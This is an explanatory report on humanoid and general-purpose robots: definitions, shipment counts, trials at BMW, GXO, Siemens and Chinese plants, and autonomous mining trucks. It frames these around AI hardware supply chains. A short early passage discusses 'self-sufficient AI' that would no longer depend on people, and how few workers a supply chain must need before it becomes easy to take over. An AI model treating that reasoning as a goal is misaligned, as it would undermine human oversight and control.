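# Humanoid and general-purpose robots in the supply chain for AI: what they can do, where they fall short, and what robots building AI hardware would require

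## What is a general-purpose robot, and what has it to do with building AI?

A general-purpose robot is one that its owner can switch to a new physical task by retraining or instructing it, without rebuilding the robot or its workplace. Most industrial robots repeat one job very well, in a space that engineers arranged around them. The best-known attempts at more flexible robots are humanoids, which have two arms and a roughly human upper body.

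AI systems run on hardware, and people still do much of the physical work of making, installing and repairing it. How much of this work robots could take over, and how soon, affects how fast the supply of AI hardware can grow and whether AI will keep depending on people.

### Four kinds of robot

An industrial arm is a jointed arm on a fixed base, usually inside a fence, that repeats programmed motions such as welding a seam or lifting a door panel. ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes an industrial robot as "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose" in its draft definition. The arm itself fits that description, because it can follow a different path when given a different program. But an arm alone does nothing useful. ISO separately defines an industrial robot *system*, which adds the tool on the end of the arm, the sensors and other equipment the task requires, and the task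 program. These additions make the system single-purpose. A different job usually requires a new gripper, new holders for the parts and a new layout inside the fence, so in practice the arm tends to stay on one job.

Warehouse vehicles carry loads across a floor. The simpler ones follow a set path along markers, while others plan a route on a stored map and can easily be sent to a new destination on that map. These vehicles cannot pick up anything except a pallet or a rack of standard size, so a person or another machine has to load and unload them. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a trade-show demonstration in which a humanoid robot took parts off a vehicle at the production line and then loaded the vehicle again.

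A mobile manipulator is one or more arms on a moving base. It can go to a new station and handle a new object there, as long as its wheels can get to the station and its arm can reach the object.

Humanoids are harder to define. ISO's draft entry requires a body, head and limbs and a robot "looking and moving like a human", and a note mentions travel by the lower limbs, which suggests legs. Others also use the word for a human-like torso on a wheeled base, so counts of humanoids depend on the definition. The looser usage is more practical because the arms and software can be much the same whether the robot has legs or wheels.

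None of these definitions of a humanoid depends on how many jobs the robot can do. A humanoid that carries only one type of basket along one route is not yet general-purpose in any strong sense. A robot might also be general-purpose without looking anything like a person. *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* (Popa, 2026) describes one such attempt, Genesis AI's wheeled robot Eno, which the company trains with the help of $300 sensor gloves and offers as an alternative to the humanoids that better-funded rivals are building.

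### One bin, three robots

Suppose a factory keeps bins of metal parts on a shelf, and a machine ten metres away uses up one bin every ten minutes.

A fixed arm cannot cross ten metres, so engineers have to either move the shelf and the machine within its reach or run a conveyor between them. They bolt the arm to the floor, fit a gripper that suits the bin, make sure every bin arrives in the same position, and put up a fence with a gate that stops the arm when someone opens it. A programmer then teaches the arm the motion by guiding it by hand or steering it with a hand-held control unit. Once set up, the arm might move a bin in 20 seconds, then sit idle until the next one arrives, which amounts to about 97% of the time.

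That idleness is the usual commercial argument for a robot that moves. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid and Schaeffler Successfully Completed Proof of Concept for Bin Picking* (2025) describes a trial in Erlangen, Germany, in which a robot picked loose bearing rings out of bins. The British robot maker Humanoid and the German parts maker Schaeffler concluded that a conventional arm would be used too little on such a job to earn back its cost, whereas a mobile robot could tend several machines. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. A robot that needs two minutes for the round trip could supply up to five of the machines in this example, or fewer once charging time is counted.

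A factory can use a robot arm on wheels without moving its shelves or machines. The robot needs a floor without steps or holes, a map with landmarks it can use to locate itself, limits on where it may go, a charging point, and sensors that stop it when someone gets in its way. It also needs a camera and software that can find a bin a few centimetres from where the robot expects it, because the robot never parks in exactly the same spot twice.

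One real use of a humanoid comes close to the imaginary one. *Welcome aboard Robo*, an article by Carstens in Schaeffler's own magazine, describes Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, loading and unloading a washing machine at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, Digit carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets there from a stamping press to a conveyor belt, which takes about a minute per trip. Agility's engineers map the site beforehand and set up each task on the spot, specifying the pick-up point, the drop-off point and the kind of object to expect. When that article was written, Digit could not detect people nearby, so it worked behind a plexiglass barrier. It worked two four-hour shifts and recharged between them.

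So the humanoid needed a map, a task set-up, a barrier and a charger, nearly the same things as the arm on wheels. Schaeffler did not have to rebuild the press or the conveyor, but it could probably have avoided that with a wheeled robot of the right height too. Legs add the ability to handle a stair or a cable on the floor, but a factory aisle may have neither.

The *cycle time* of such a robot is how long it takes to do the task once, here from reaching for one bin to being ready for the next. An *intervention* is any time a person must step in to correct the robot, restart it or take over. A robot with a short cycle time can still perform poorly if it drops every twentieth bin and someone has to step in.

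Most writers on robots use *degree of freedom* to mean one independent direction in which a joint can move. ISO prefers to keep the term for the motion of a body in space, which six numbers can describe, three for position and three for orientation. That is why many industrial arms have six joints. A human hand alone has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom.

*Teleoperation* means that a person at a distance controls the robot's movements in real time. Bomb disposal teams and surgeons have used it for years. Robot companies use it to do work that the robot cannot manage by itself, and to record examples for the robot to learn from. The robot learns a *policy*, a program that turns what it senses at each moment into its next movements. The fixed arm's task program is a list of motions that a person wrote or taught in advance, so it fails if a bin is in the wrong place, whereas a good policy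 would adjust. A humanoid at work may be controlled by a policy or by a hidden operator, so it helps to ask which. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation.

### The argument over the human shape

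One argument for copying the human body is that factories, warehouses and power stations were built for people, with stairs, door handles, shelves at chest height and tools that fit a hand. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says in a position paper that a robot with human mechanics could have an advantage to the extent that our surroundings suit the human body. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* finds that advantage at older sites and hazardous ones, where an inspection robot has to climb stairs, cross catwalks and reach panels.

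The condition holds for a refinery from the 1970s, but much less for a building that hasn't been designed yet, because the architect can leave out the steps. If robots ever do a large part of the work in new factories and data centres, the owners of those buildings can lay out the floors for wheels.

A second argument is that one design could do many jobs. A maker could produce a single model in large numbers instead of engineering a new machine for each task, and a buyer whose product changed could keep the robot. This is attractive, but it is an argument for generality, which depends at least as much on the robot's control policy and hands as on its lower body.

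The first drawback of the human shape is that it is hard to balance. A two-legged robot generally falls over when the power fails, while a wheeled base stays upright. Newman (2026) writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a robot on wheels can carry more weight, which eases the problems of strength, endurance and power for electronics, and is less likely to fall over, but it cannot step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard, and it generally cannot climb stairs.

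Energy is a related difficulty. McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while working shifts last eight to twelve. Humanoids also need many actuators, the powered units that move the joints. A Schaeffler manager whom Carstens interviewed counts about 28 in a humanoid without its hands and another ten to twenty in each hand, compared with six in a six-jointed arm. Each actuator adds to the price and can break. McKinsey puts the cost of today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 each and thinks they would start to compete with human labour across the main industries at $20,000 to $50,000.

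The strongest objection to humanoids is that even one that works well must compete with a simpler robot assisted by a person. Cotra and Lee debate this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has followed self-driving cars and delivery robots, points out that for most tasks a simpler robot already exists that is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair, and does 90% of the job. It only needs someone to set the box of parts down next to it. Lee expects this combination to stay cheaper than a humanoid for a long time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks humanoids are more likely held back by their brains than their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies much more useful, and fairly suddenly.

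*Humanoid Robots* (2025), from the industry federation IFR, predicts that humanoids will complement the types of robot now on the market, not replace them. One would expect this forecast from a federation whose board includes established makers of conventional robots, but nothing in the Schaeffler case contradicts it.

### From the mine to the data centre

AI hardware is the product of a long chain of work. Miners dig copper ore, quartz and many other minerals, and refiners turn these into metals and very pure silicon. Component makers produce circuit boards, capacitors, cables, fans and power supplies. Chip factories, known as fabs, print circuits onto discs of silicon, and packaging plants cut the discs into chips and mount them, often with memory, on a base that connects them to the rest of the machine. Assembly workers build the chips and components into servers and the servers into racks.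 Construction crews build the data centre and install its wiring and cooling, and power companies build and run the plants and lines that supply its electricity. Technicians replace whatever fails in the data centre and in the mines, fabs and power stations it depends on.

Whether people are needed at each of these links matters for two reasons. The first is that the chain delivers no faster than its slowest link. If robots did everything except the wiring of data centres, the supply of AI hardware would grow only as fast as the industry could find electricians. A robot that can do nearly all of a job doesn't help much either. In Lee's example, if robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

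The other reason is that AI systems depend on people. As long as any part of the supply chain needs human workers, AI systems cannot outlast people for long. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could, because they would have the machines to maintain themselves and make more of themselves. She also thinks the number of people the chain needs is worth tracking, since a chain that requires a million willing workers is much harder to take over than one that requires a thousand.

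General-purpose robots matter here because building AI involves many small, scattered jobs. A leading fab earns enough to justify special machinery for almost any routine step. It is less obvious that anyone would design a dedicated robot to pull fibre-optic cable through a crawl space, or for each of the thousands of minor parts in a power station. Cotra argues that robots able to learn many tasks will do these jobs. Lee doubts that they will do so at a price anyone wants to pay, at least for some decades.

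Very few such robots exist at present. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against about 570,000 robotic arms. It also estimates production of 81,000 four-legged robots, used mainly for inspection and security, 16 million drones, and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. IFR's later *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) gives a figure for industrial robots slightly higher than Epoch's for arms, with more than 600,000 new robots in 2025 and five million in operation. IFR counts about 7,000 humanoids sold that year, less than half of Epoch's figure, but it excludes those under 140 cm. Denain and Rivière find that most buyers wanted their humanoids for research or marketing, since most of the machines cannot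 yet do much useful work, so even the 16,000 overstates the labour available.

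## How many humanoids work in factories and warehouses, and how well do they do?

Robot makers shipped between 19,000 and 30,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than the roughly 16,000 they built in all of 2025. About 4,000 of the new robots went to factories and warehouses, and probably not all of those do regular work yet. In deployments with published numbers, the robots were mostly in trials. Nearly all of them moved bins or parts to where the next machine or worker needed them.

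### Four counts of the same six months

The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up nearly 300% from a year earlier (杨, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, 2026). It puts third-quarter shipments at more than 16,000, bringing the total for the year so far to over 38,000 (东方财富网, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). In August, Counterpoint expected shipments of over 50,000 for the whole of 2026, a rise of 210%. That implies about 16,000 for 2025, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

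Other counts for the first half differ considerably. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. ChinaTechNews (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. The highest figure is over one and a half times the lowest.

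Differing definitions probably explain part of the spread, as they did with IFR's and Epoch's figures for 2025. Each firm has to decide whether to count wheeled robots and small ones.

IDC and Counterpoint also disagree about individual makers. IDC has the higher total but lower figures for the two market leaders, both Chinese. It counts 8,600 robots from AgiBot and about 5,000 from Unitree, while Counterpoint counts 9,700 and more than 7,000. That leaves some 11,000 robots from all other makers in IDC's count, but only about 5,000 in Counterpoint's. So IDC either covers more small makers or accepts more kinds of machine as humanoids. Neither would explain why its Unitree figure is lower. Leaving out the G1, the small model that makes up most of Unitree's shipments, wouldn't explain it either, because that would have cut Unitree's total by far more than 2,000.

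These figures may depend on whether a robot is counted when it is built, shipped or delivered. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) quotes AgiBot managers who put the company's total production at 15,000 in June, up from 5,000 six months earlier. AgiBot therefore built 10,000 robots in those six months, compared with 9,700 or 8,600 shipped.

Makers' forecasts are more doubtful than any of these counts. AgiBot's managers expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint estimates that all makers worldwide combined had shipped about 38,000 by the end of September.

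### What the buyers wanted them for

Counterpoint also breaks down the first-half shipments by use. Entertainment, research, teaching and data collection together made up more than 60%, visitor guidance and shops about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. On a total of 22,000, that is about 2,900 robots for factories and 1,100 for warehouses and other logistics sites.

IDC and Counterpoint use different categories and disagree on how many robots Unitree sold, but their estimates of robots shipped for commercial use are close. IDC puts 69% of shipments in laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The remaining 31% of the 25,000 robots it counted is about 7,700 for industry, shops, logistics and tourism, compared with about 8,100 in the matching groups in Counterpoint's count.

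The entertainment robots are often rented. AgiBot's small X2 is popular in China's rental market for shows and events, while Unitree's G1 sells mainly to researchers and schools. Robots bought for data collection repeat factory tasks, often under teleoperation, to produce training examples rather than goods. Leju, which shipped 650 humanoids in the half-year, has placed robots in several data-collection centres. Another centre opened in May in Cixi, a manufacturing town in Zhejiang, with 40 robots and mock-ups of workplaces from nine local industries, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). The centre's operators expect a little over 90 hours of useful training a day once it is fully running, or just over two hours per robot.

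Prices point to the same mix of buyers. IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, and a G1 starts at around $16,000. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 of its Digit robots, or $300,000 each, though the total may include services. The average could be below $30,000 only if most of the robots sold were small, cheap models unsuited to lifting a bin of metal parts.

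The figure of 4,000 also counts purchases, so it may include robots that are in pilot projects or still unpacked. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robot-hand maker LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 and that the number actually working was in the low thousands. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) relays his estimate. Zhou sells parts to this industry, so he has little reason to understate these numbers.

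It isn't clear that factories are catching up. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint. Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, says a shortage of profitable work for the robots is holding back large-scale use more than manufacturing capacity is.

### Deployments with published numbers

Reports on five deployments give enough detail for a rough comparison. Figure, an American start-up, described its robot's work at a BMW plant in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, and BMW Group published its own account. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) covers a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where the Digit robot moved totes (reusable plastic bins). Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026) describes a test in one of its own factories. The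 other two deployments were at Chinese electronics plants.

| Robot and site | Task | Robots | Duration | Rate | Success and interventions | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW, Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | One at a time | About 1,250 hours over 10 or 11 months | About 72 parts an hour, worked out from the totals | Targets only: above 99% per shift, no interventions | Figure and BMW Group |
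| Digit, GXO, Flowery Branch | Moving totes from mobile robots to a conveyor | Not stated | Under contract since June 2024 | Over 100,000 totes in all | Not stated | Agility Robotics, later GXO |
| HMND 01, Siemens, Erlangen | Moving totes from a stack to a conveyor | One | Two weeks | 60 totes an hour | Above 90%; over 30 minutes at a stretch without help | Siemens |
| AgiBot, Longcheer, Nanchang | Loading and unloading on a tablet line | Eight | Six days, round the clock | Not stated | 100% at telling good products from bad | AgiBot, through Shanghai Municipal Government |
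| PIABOT G2, an unnamed electronics maker | Not specified | One | Eight hours | About 285 tasks an hour | No errors | PIABOT, through People's Daily |

A customer's numbers are more trustworthy than a maker's, because the customer has to work with the robot. But customers are not neutral either. Siemens sells design software to robot makers, and BMW presents its pilot as proof of how modern its factories are.

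### Figure at BMW

The Spartanburg case is the best documented, partly because the maker and the customer at first gave different accounts. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that "a fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesman said that one robot at a time was practising with parts outside production hours. In March the work moved into production hours, still with one robot doing one task.

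The robot's job was to take three pieces of sheet metal from a rack or bin and place them on a fixture, to within 5 mm, so that ordinary industrial arms could weld them. BMW required a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot worked ten hours a day, Monday to Friday, and loaded more than 90,000 parts in total.

At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, so the robot appears to have loaded three parts for each of the 30,000 cars that Figure credits it with helping to build. At ten hours a day, 1,250 hours is 125 working days, or about six months' work for one robot. This fits both BMW's description and Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime" within the eleven months.

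The robot's speed was less impressive. It completed 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, an average of one every 150 seconds, against the required 84. That gave the factory 72 parts an hour. The robot may have spent much of the time waiting for the welding cell, so it could still have met the requirement when it had work to do.

Figure lists the 84-second cycle time as a requirement, and a success rate above 99% and zero interventions as targets, but doesn't give the results. Some later accounts, including humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*, present the cycle time and success rate as achieved. The most useful number for judging how much labour the robot saved is how often someone had to pause or reset it. Figure must have that number, since it writes of "every intervention logged". It does disclose that the forearm was the part that failed most.

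BMW confirms the hours and the parts, and calls the project a successful pilot that showed "measurable added value", but gives no figure for it. BMW also found that motions the robot had learned in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than it had expected. The company chose a favourable place for the trial, a body shop that was already highly automated and whose staff were used to new machines.

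Figure then retired the model and took it back. Its successor, Figure 03, started a different task at Spartanburg in June 2026, according to BMW Group (2026). It picks unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This is harder than loading a fixture because the parts lie at odd angles and partly hide one another, and the robot also has to pull the loaded trolley. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the work a "first demonstration" and gives no rate or success figure. BMW was still testing humanoids at the plant in August, a year and a half after the talk of a fleet, when The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) carried a photograph of a group of them "undergoing field tests".

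### Digit at GXO and elsewhere

Digit's work at GXO is closer to regular use. GXO tried the robot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract for the robots as a service in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them onto a conveyor. Digit has also stacked totes on the floor.

Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. If the count began with the contract, about 17 months earlier, that is about 270 totes per working day. Digit takes about a minute per basket at Schaeffler. At that pace, one robot could move 270 totes in four and a half hours, though Agility may have had more than one on site. A year later GXO still gave the total as "more than 100,000", but it may not have updated the figure.

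Agility's listing on Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 provided better evidence of scale. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company's filing shows revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026, no robot sales in that period, and three robots at its flagship customer. If Agility had earned all of that revenue by hiring out robots at an illustrative $20 an hour, it would have sold about 8,700 hours of work, which is what eight or nine full-time employees would do in six months.

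The company also claims a total of 65,000 operating hours, which humanoid.guide attributes to nine customer facilities. At the same $20 an hour, those hours would be worth $1.3 million, so either most of them date from before 2026 or customers paid very little for them. The filing also describes its nine facilities as "committed", and a customer can commit a facility long before a robot arrives.

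The order book looks much stronger, but the $300 million order comes from a related party (a buyer with ties to Agility), and the robots will not ship until 2027. GXO's plans are more persuasive. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that GXO will bring Digit to warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee from early 2027. GXO has watched the robot for three years and wants more of it, so it presumably sees some value in it, even if the numbers involved are small.

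Besides GXO and Schaeffler, Agility's named customers include Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre. These accounts name Toyota only as a customer and don't report how well the robot performs there.

### Short trials in Germany and China

At its electronics factory in Erlangen, Siemens tested the HMND 01 Alpha, a wheeled robot from the company Humanoid. The robot took totes of two sizes off a stack, drove them to a conveyor and set them down where workers could collect them. Siemens reports that the robot met every target, including 60 totes an hour and more than eight hours of uptime. Digit's pace at Schaeffler is about the same, at one container a minute.

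The targets were modest, though. At 60 totes an hour, a success rate just above 90% allows almost six failed moves an hour. The robot was available for a full shift, but Siemens reports only "more than 30 minutes" of continuous running without help, so a person may have had to step in once or twice an hour. Still, Siemens published the targets with the results, which makes its two-week test more informative than some much longer deployments.

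At Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang, eight AgiBot robots ran day and night from 23 to 28 June 2026, loading, unloading and transferring products to within 1 mm. The 100% success rate that AgiBot claims is for telling good products from defective ones, not for picking things up and putting them down, which is where robots usually fail. AgiBot's Yao Maoqing says the robots were performing real production functions, and the same article describes the run as "prototype validation", but both descriptions could fit a trial on a live line.

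AgiBot also disclosed how long set-up took, which makers rarely do. The first workstation took about four months, and each later copy took one to two weeks, which is quick for a new robot station. The four months are a better guide to how long a new job takes, at least for now, because the copies repeated the same job.

Other Chinese makers report strong results on very narrow tasks. Aitu, a sewing technology company, has robots on trial at three clothing manufacturers, where they separate pieces of fabric and lay them flat for sewing. With one type of product and one fabric, they succeed 97% of the time, and over 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. PIABOT put its G2 robot on a line that makes seat-belt parts, where it taps screw threads into aluminium. A worker took about 18 seconds per piece, and the robot took as little as 12.9. This is a rare case of a maker comparing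 its robot with the person who did the job before and finding the robot faster, though "as little as" suggests a best time, not an average.

All these numbers come from the companies that sell the robots, though their managers are fairly frank about the limits. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, says humanoids are "still at the learning stage" and can do single steps well but can't run a whole production process without people. He expects companies to spend until 2028 proving robots on single steps, and to start combining several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

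### Orders, acceptance tests and pilots

UBTECH, a listed Chinese maker, sells its Walker S series, including the Walker S2, to car and electronics manufacturers. It delivered about a thousand humanoids in the first half of 2026 and raised its forecast for Walker S shipments that year from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. According to Siemens, its software partner, UBTECH aims to produce more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026. If it ships 5,000, it could account for a large share of the humanoids that go to factories that year. Orders this large suggest that customers expect the robots to be useful, but delivery figures don't measure how well they work.

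Galbot, which shipped about 1,100 robots in the half-year, announced in March that its S1 had passed acceptance on a production line at CATL, the Chinese battery maker. The S1 has two arms on a wheeled base and is built for heavy loads. Acceptance normally means that the customer has checked a machine against an agreed specification and taken it over, so it is stronger evidence than a demonstration. How much stronger depends on the specification, including whether the robot must work at a worker's full speed or only half of it.

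European and American car makers are still at the pilot stage. BMW is testing two humanoids at its Leipzig plant, DW reports. They are wheeled AEON robots from the Swedish measurement company Hexagon, and BMW plans to use them on high-voltage batteries and exterior parts. BMW assesses every such robot on paper, tests it in a laboratory on tasks from BMW plants, and gives it a short factory trial before starting a pilot. AEON had its first trial in December 2025 and was due to begin its pilot in the summer of 2026.

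Hyundai is testing the Atlas robot, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a car plant near Savannah, Georgia. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics said in an interview that full integration into factories was still years away (cited by Charles in *BMW Doubles Down On Free Labor, Adding Humanoid Robots In Europe*). Playter was well placed to judge and had reason to be more optimistic. Mercedes-Benz has tried another humanoid, Apollo, on logistics and quality checks.

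### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla has announced larger numbers of humanoids than anyone else, but by its own account its robots had done very little factory work by early 2026. It had planned to build 5,000 Optimus humanoids for its own factories in 2025. In mid-2025, the technology news site The Information reported that it had built a few hundred, according to humanoid.guide. On an earnings call on 28 January 2026, Elon Musk said that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way" and that the robots were there mainly to learn.

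Larger claims still circulate, such as that Tesla has built more than 50,000 of the robots or that over a thousand work on its production lines. According to humanoid.guide, none of these claims comes from Tesla, which had not published any production count as of July.

Tesla's production of its Optimus humanoid picked up during 2026. In early May, the company stopped making its Model S and Model X cars and turned their line in Fremont, California, over to Optimus. According to a report by The Information, cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000.

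Tesla keeps most of these robots in-house for testing, training and data collection. Some work in its factories, but in tightly controlled areas, under supervision, and on specific tasks that engineers have programmed them to do. This makes them more like conventional industrial robots than general-purpose ones. Their hands are also fragile. Tesla plans to sell a different version from the one it builds now, and that version must first pass stricter tests of durability and reliability.

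On the next earnings call, on 21 October, Musk spoke of "early production". He said Tesla had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year, and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). A few hundred robots a week is roughly 2% of that rate. In January, Musk had said that sales to the public were likely by the end of 2027. In October, he planned to ship the first robots to customers some time in 2027, starting with industrial users. Until those customers have their robots, nearly everything known about how well Optimus works will come from Tesla or from leaks.

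Optimus also complicates the shipment counts. At several hundred a week, Tesla will build thousands of them between August and the end of 2026. A research firm that counts only robots sold to customers would leave them all out, while one that counts robots built would add them to a worldwide total of perhaps 50,000.

### What other robots do in the same buildings

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most of its robots are low wheeled platforms that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the goods. Based on Counterpoint's shares, logistics companies worldwide took about 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Manufacturers took about 2,900, compared with around 300,000 conventional industrial robots in a typical six months.

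Conventional robots have had a long head start over humanoids. Amazon has been adding them since 2012, and it could design warehouses around machines that only carry shelves. Humanoid makers are targeting the remaining work in such warehouses. A humanoid might therefore do less in total than a wheeled platform and still be worth having, if it takes over a job that no simpler machine can do.

In BMW's body shop, transport robots already bring almost all the material to the line and fixed arms do the welding, so the humanoid carried metal between them. At GXO, Digit moves bins between wheeled robots and a conveyor. In both places, engineers had automated the steps on either side long before but left the handover to people, probably because the parts or bins don't always arrive in quite the same position.

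That is a real niche, but the Erlangen test shows that little of it depends on the human shape. A wheeled robot there moved totes about as fast as the legged Digit does. Galbot's S1 and the AEON robots at Leipzig also have wheels.

The handover jobs are also only a small part of what people still do in a factory. Hyundai's plant near Savannah employs 1,500 people alongside more than 1,000 conventional robots.

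## What do robots do in mines?

Mines have gone further than factories in removing operators from their machines, almost entirely without using humanoids. By mid-2025, nearly 4,000 haul trucks ran without drivers, and the larger ones each carry close to 300 tonnes. Most of these trucks carry coal, iron ore or waste rock rather than the copper and quartz that AI hardware needs or the rare earths in robots' motors.

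### From the rock face to the mill

In an open-pit mine, rigs drill a pattern of holes and a crew fills them with explosives. After the blast, excavators load the broken rock into trucks, which take ore to a crusher and waste to a dump. Conveyors carry the crushed ore to a plant that grinds it and separates out the valuable part.

Mine drills often run with nobody on board. Rio Tinto coordinates driverless drills, trucks and trains in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron ore region, from a centre near Perth, more than 1,500 km away (Evans, *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*). Fortescue, another Pilbara miner, has ordered A$350 million of autonomous electric drills, according to the mining institute AusIMM. In many South African shafts, machines have replaced the people who held rock drills, Daily Maverick (2026) reports, though these machines may still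 have operators.

Loading is less automated. In most open pits a person still sits in the excavator, because the rock pile changes shape with every scoop. Underground, operators can drive loaders from a safe distance. At Australia's Reward gold mine, a remotely operated loader works in narrow tunnels and reaches ore that earlier miners left behind, according to Technology Magazine's *Why Robotics are Key to Codelco's 'Zero Exposure Mine' Plan*. Bulldozers usually still have drivers too. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) finds that mines have automated them less often than trucks.

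Crushing and processing look more like work at a chemical plant. Operators run the equipment from a control room, and most of the hands-on work is inspection, cleaning and repair. Sorting can also be automatic. Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026) describes a robot that recognises waste rock and separates it from coal.

### How a haul truck drives itself

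Engineers first make a digital map of the mine's roads, with lanes, speed limits, loading points and dumps, and they update it as the pit changes shape. The truck locates itself on the map by satellite. Ordinary satellite positioning can be metres out, so a base station at a surveyed spot measures the error and broadcasts corrections that reduce the error to a few centimetres.

A traffic system assigns the truck to an excavator and reserves the road ahead so that other driverless trucks stay out of it. Graders, water carts and pick-ups nearby carry transmitters that report their positions. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, the trucks exchange data with these vehicles and with a control room in Perth, about 1,100 km away, according to Global Mining Review.

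Radar and laser scanners detect things that are not on the map, such as a fallen boulder. The software does not have to identify the object, because the truck stops and a controller checks the camera picture or sends someone to look. The truck also stops if it loses its position or its radio link, since a stopped truck on a closed road is fairly safe.

Sometimes a person has to drive a driverless truck remotely to get it out of trouble, which requires a connection with little delay. Huawei, which supplies the 5G network at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, reports a delay of 20 milliseconds. A truck at 36 km/h travels 20 cm in that time.

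### Trucks, tonnes and accidents

The research firm GlobalData counted 3,832 driverless haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier, the trade site Mining Technology reports. China had 2,090 of them, Australia 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208. China's fleet almost quadrupled over that year, while the rest of the world's grew by about 15%.

By the end of 2025, China alone had more than 4,000 driverless trucks, according to industry statistics cited by Xinhua. Either the Chinese fleet nearly doubled in five months or the two counts are based on different definitions of a driverless truck. Either way, GlobalData's forecast of close to 5,000 worldwide by the end of 2030 looks much too low, since another year of growth like the last would push the total past it.

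The largest fleets in GlobalData's count belonged to two Chinese companies, China Energy with 509 trucks and Guanghui Energy with 420. BHP had 360 and Rio Tinto had 305. More than 90% of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are now driverless, according to Evans. Fortescue has 190 driverless trucks, according to AusIMM, and has ordered 360 battery-electric driverless trucks for delivery by 2030, some of which may replace trucks it already has.

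Suppliers' totals have kept rising in 2026. The Japanese maker Komatsu has put its 1,000th driverless truck into service (Canadian Mining Journal). The Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). Its competitor Eacon had installed its system on more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks by October, according to an announcement covered by Edstrom (2026) in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*. Adding these figures together could count some trucks twice, because one company may build a truck that another automates. Many Chinese trucks are also far smaller than the 290-tonne Komatsu model, so China's share of the trucks is larger than its share of the rock they move.

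Roy Hill's driverless trucks had moved more than 250 million tonnes by October 2025 and more than 500 million by November 2026, when The Construction Index published *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). For 78 trucks over those 13 months, the increase averages about 8,000 tonnes per truck per day. If an average load is 250 tonnes, each truck delivers a load every 45 minutes, day and night.

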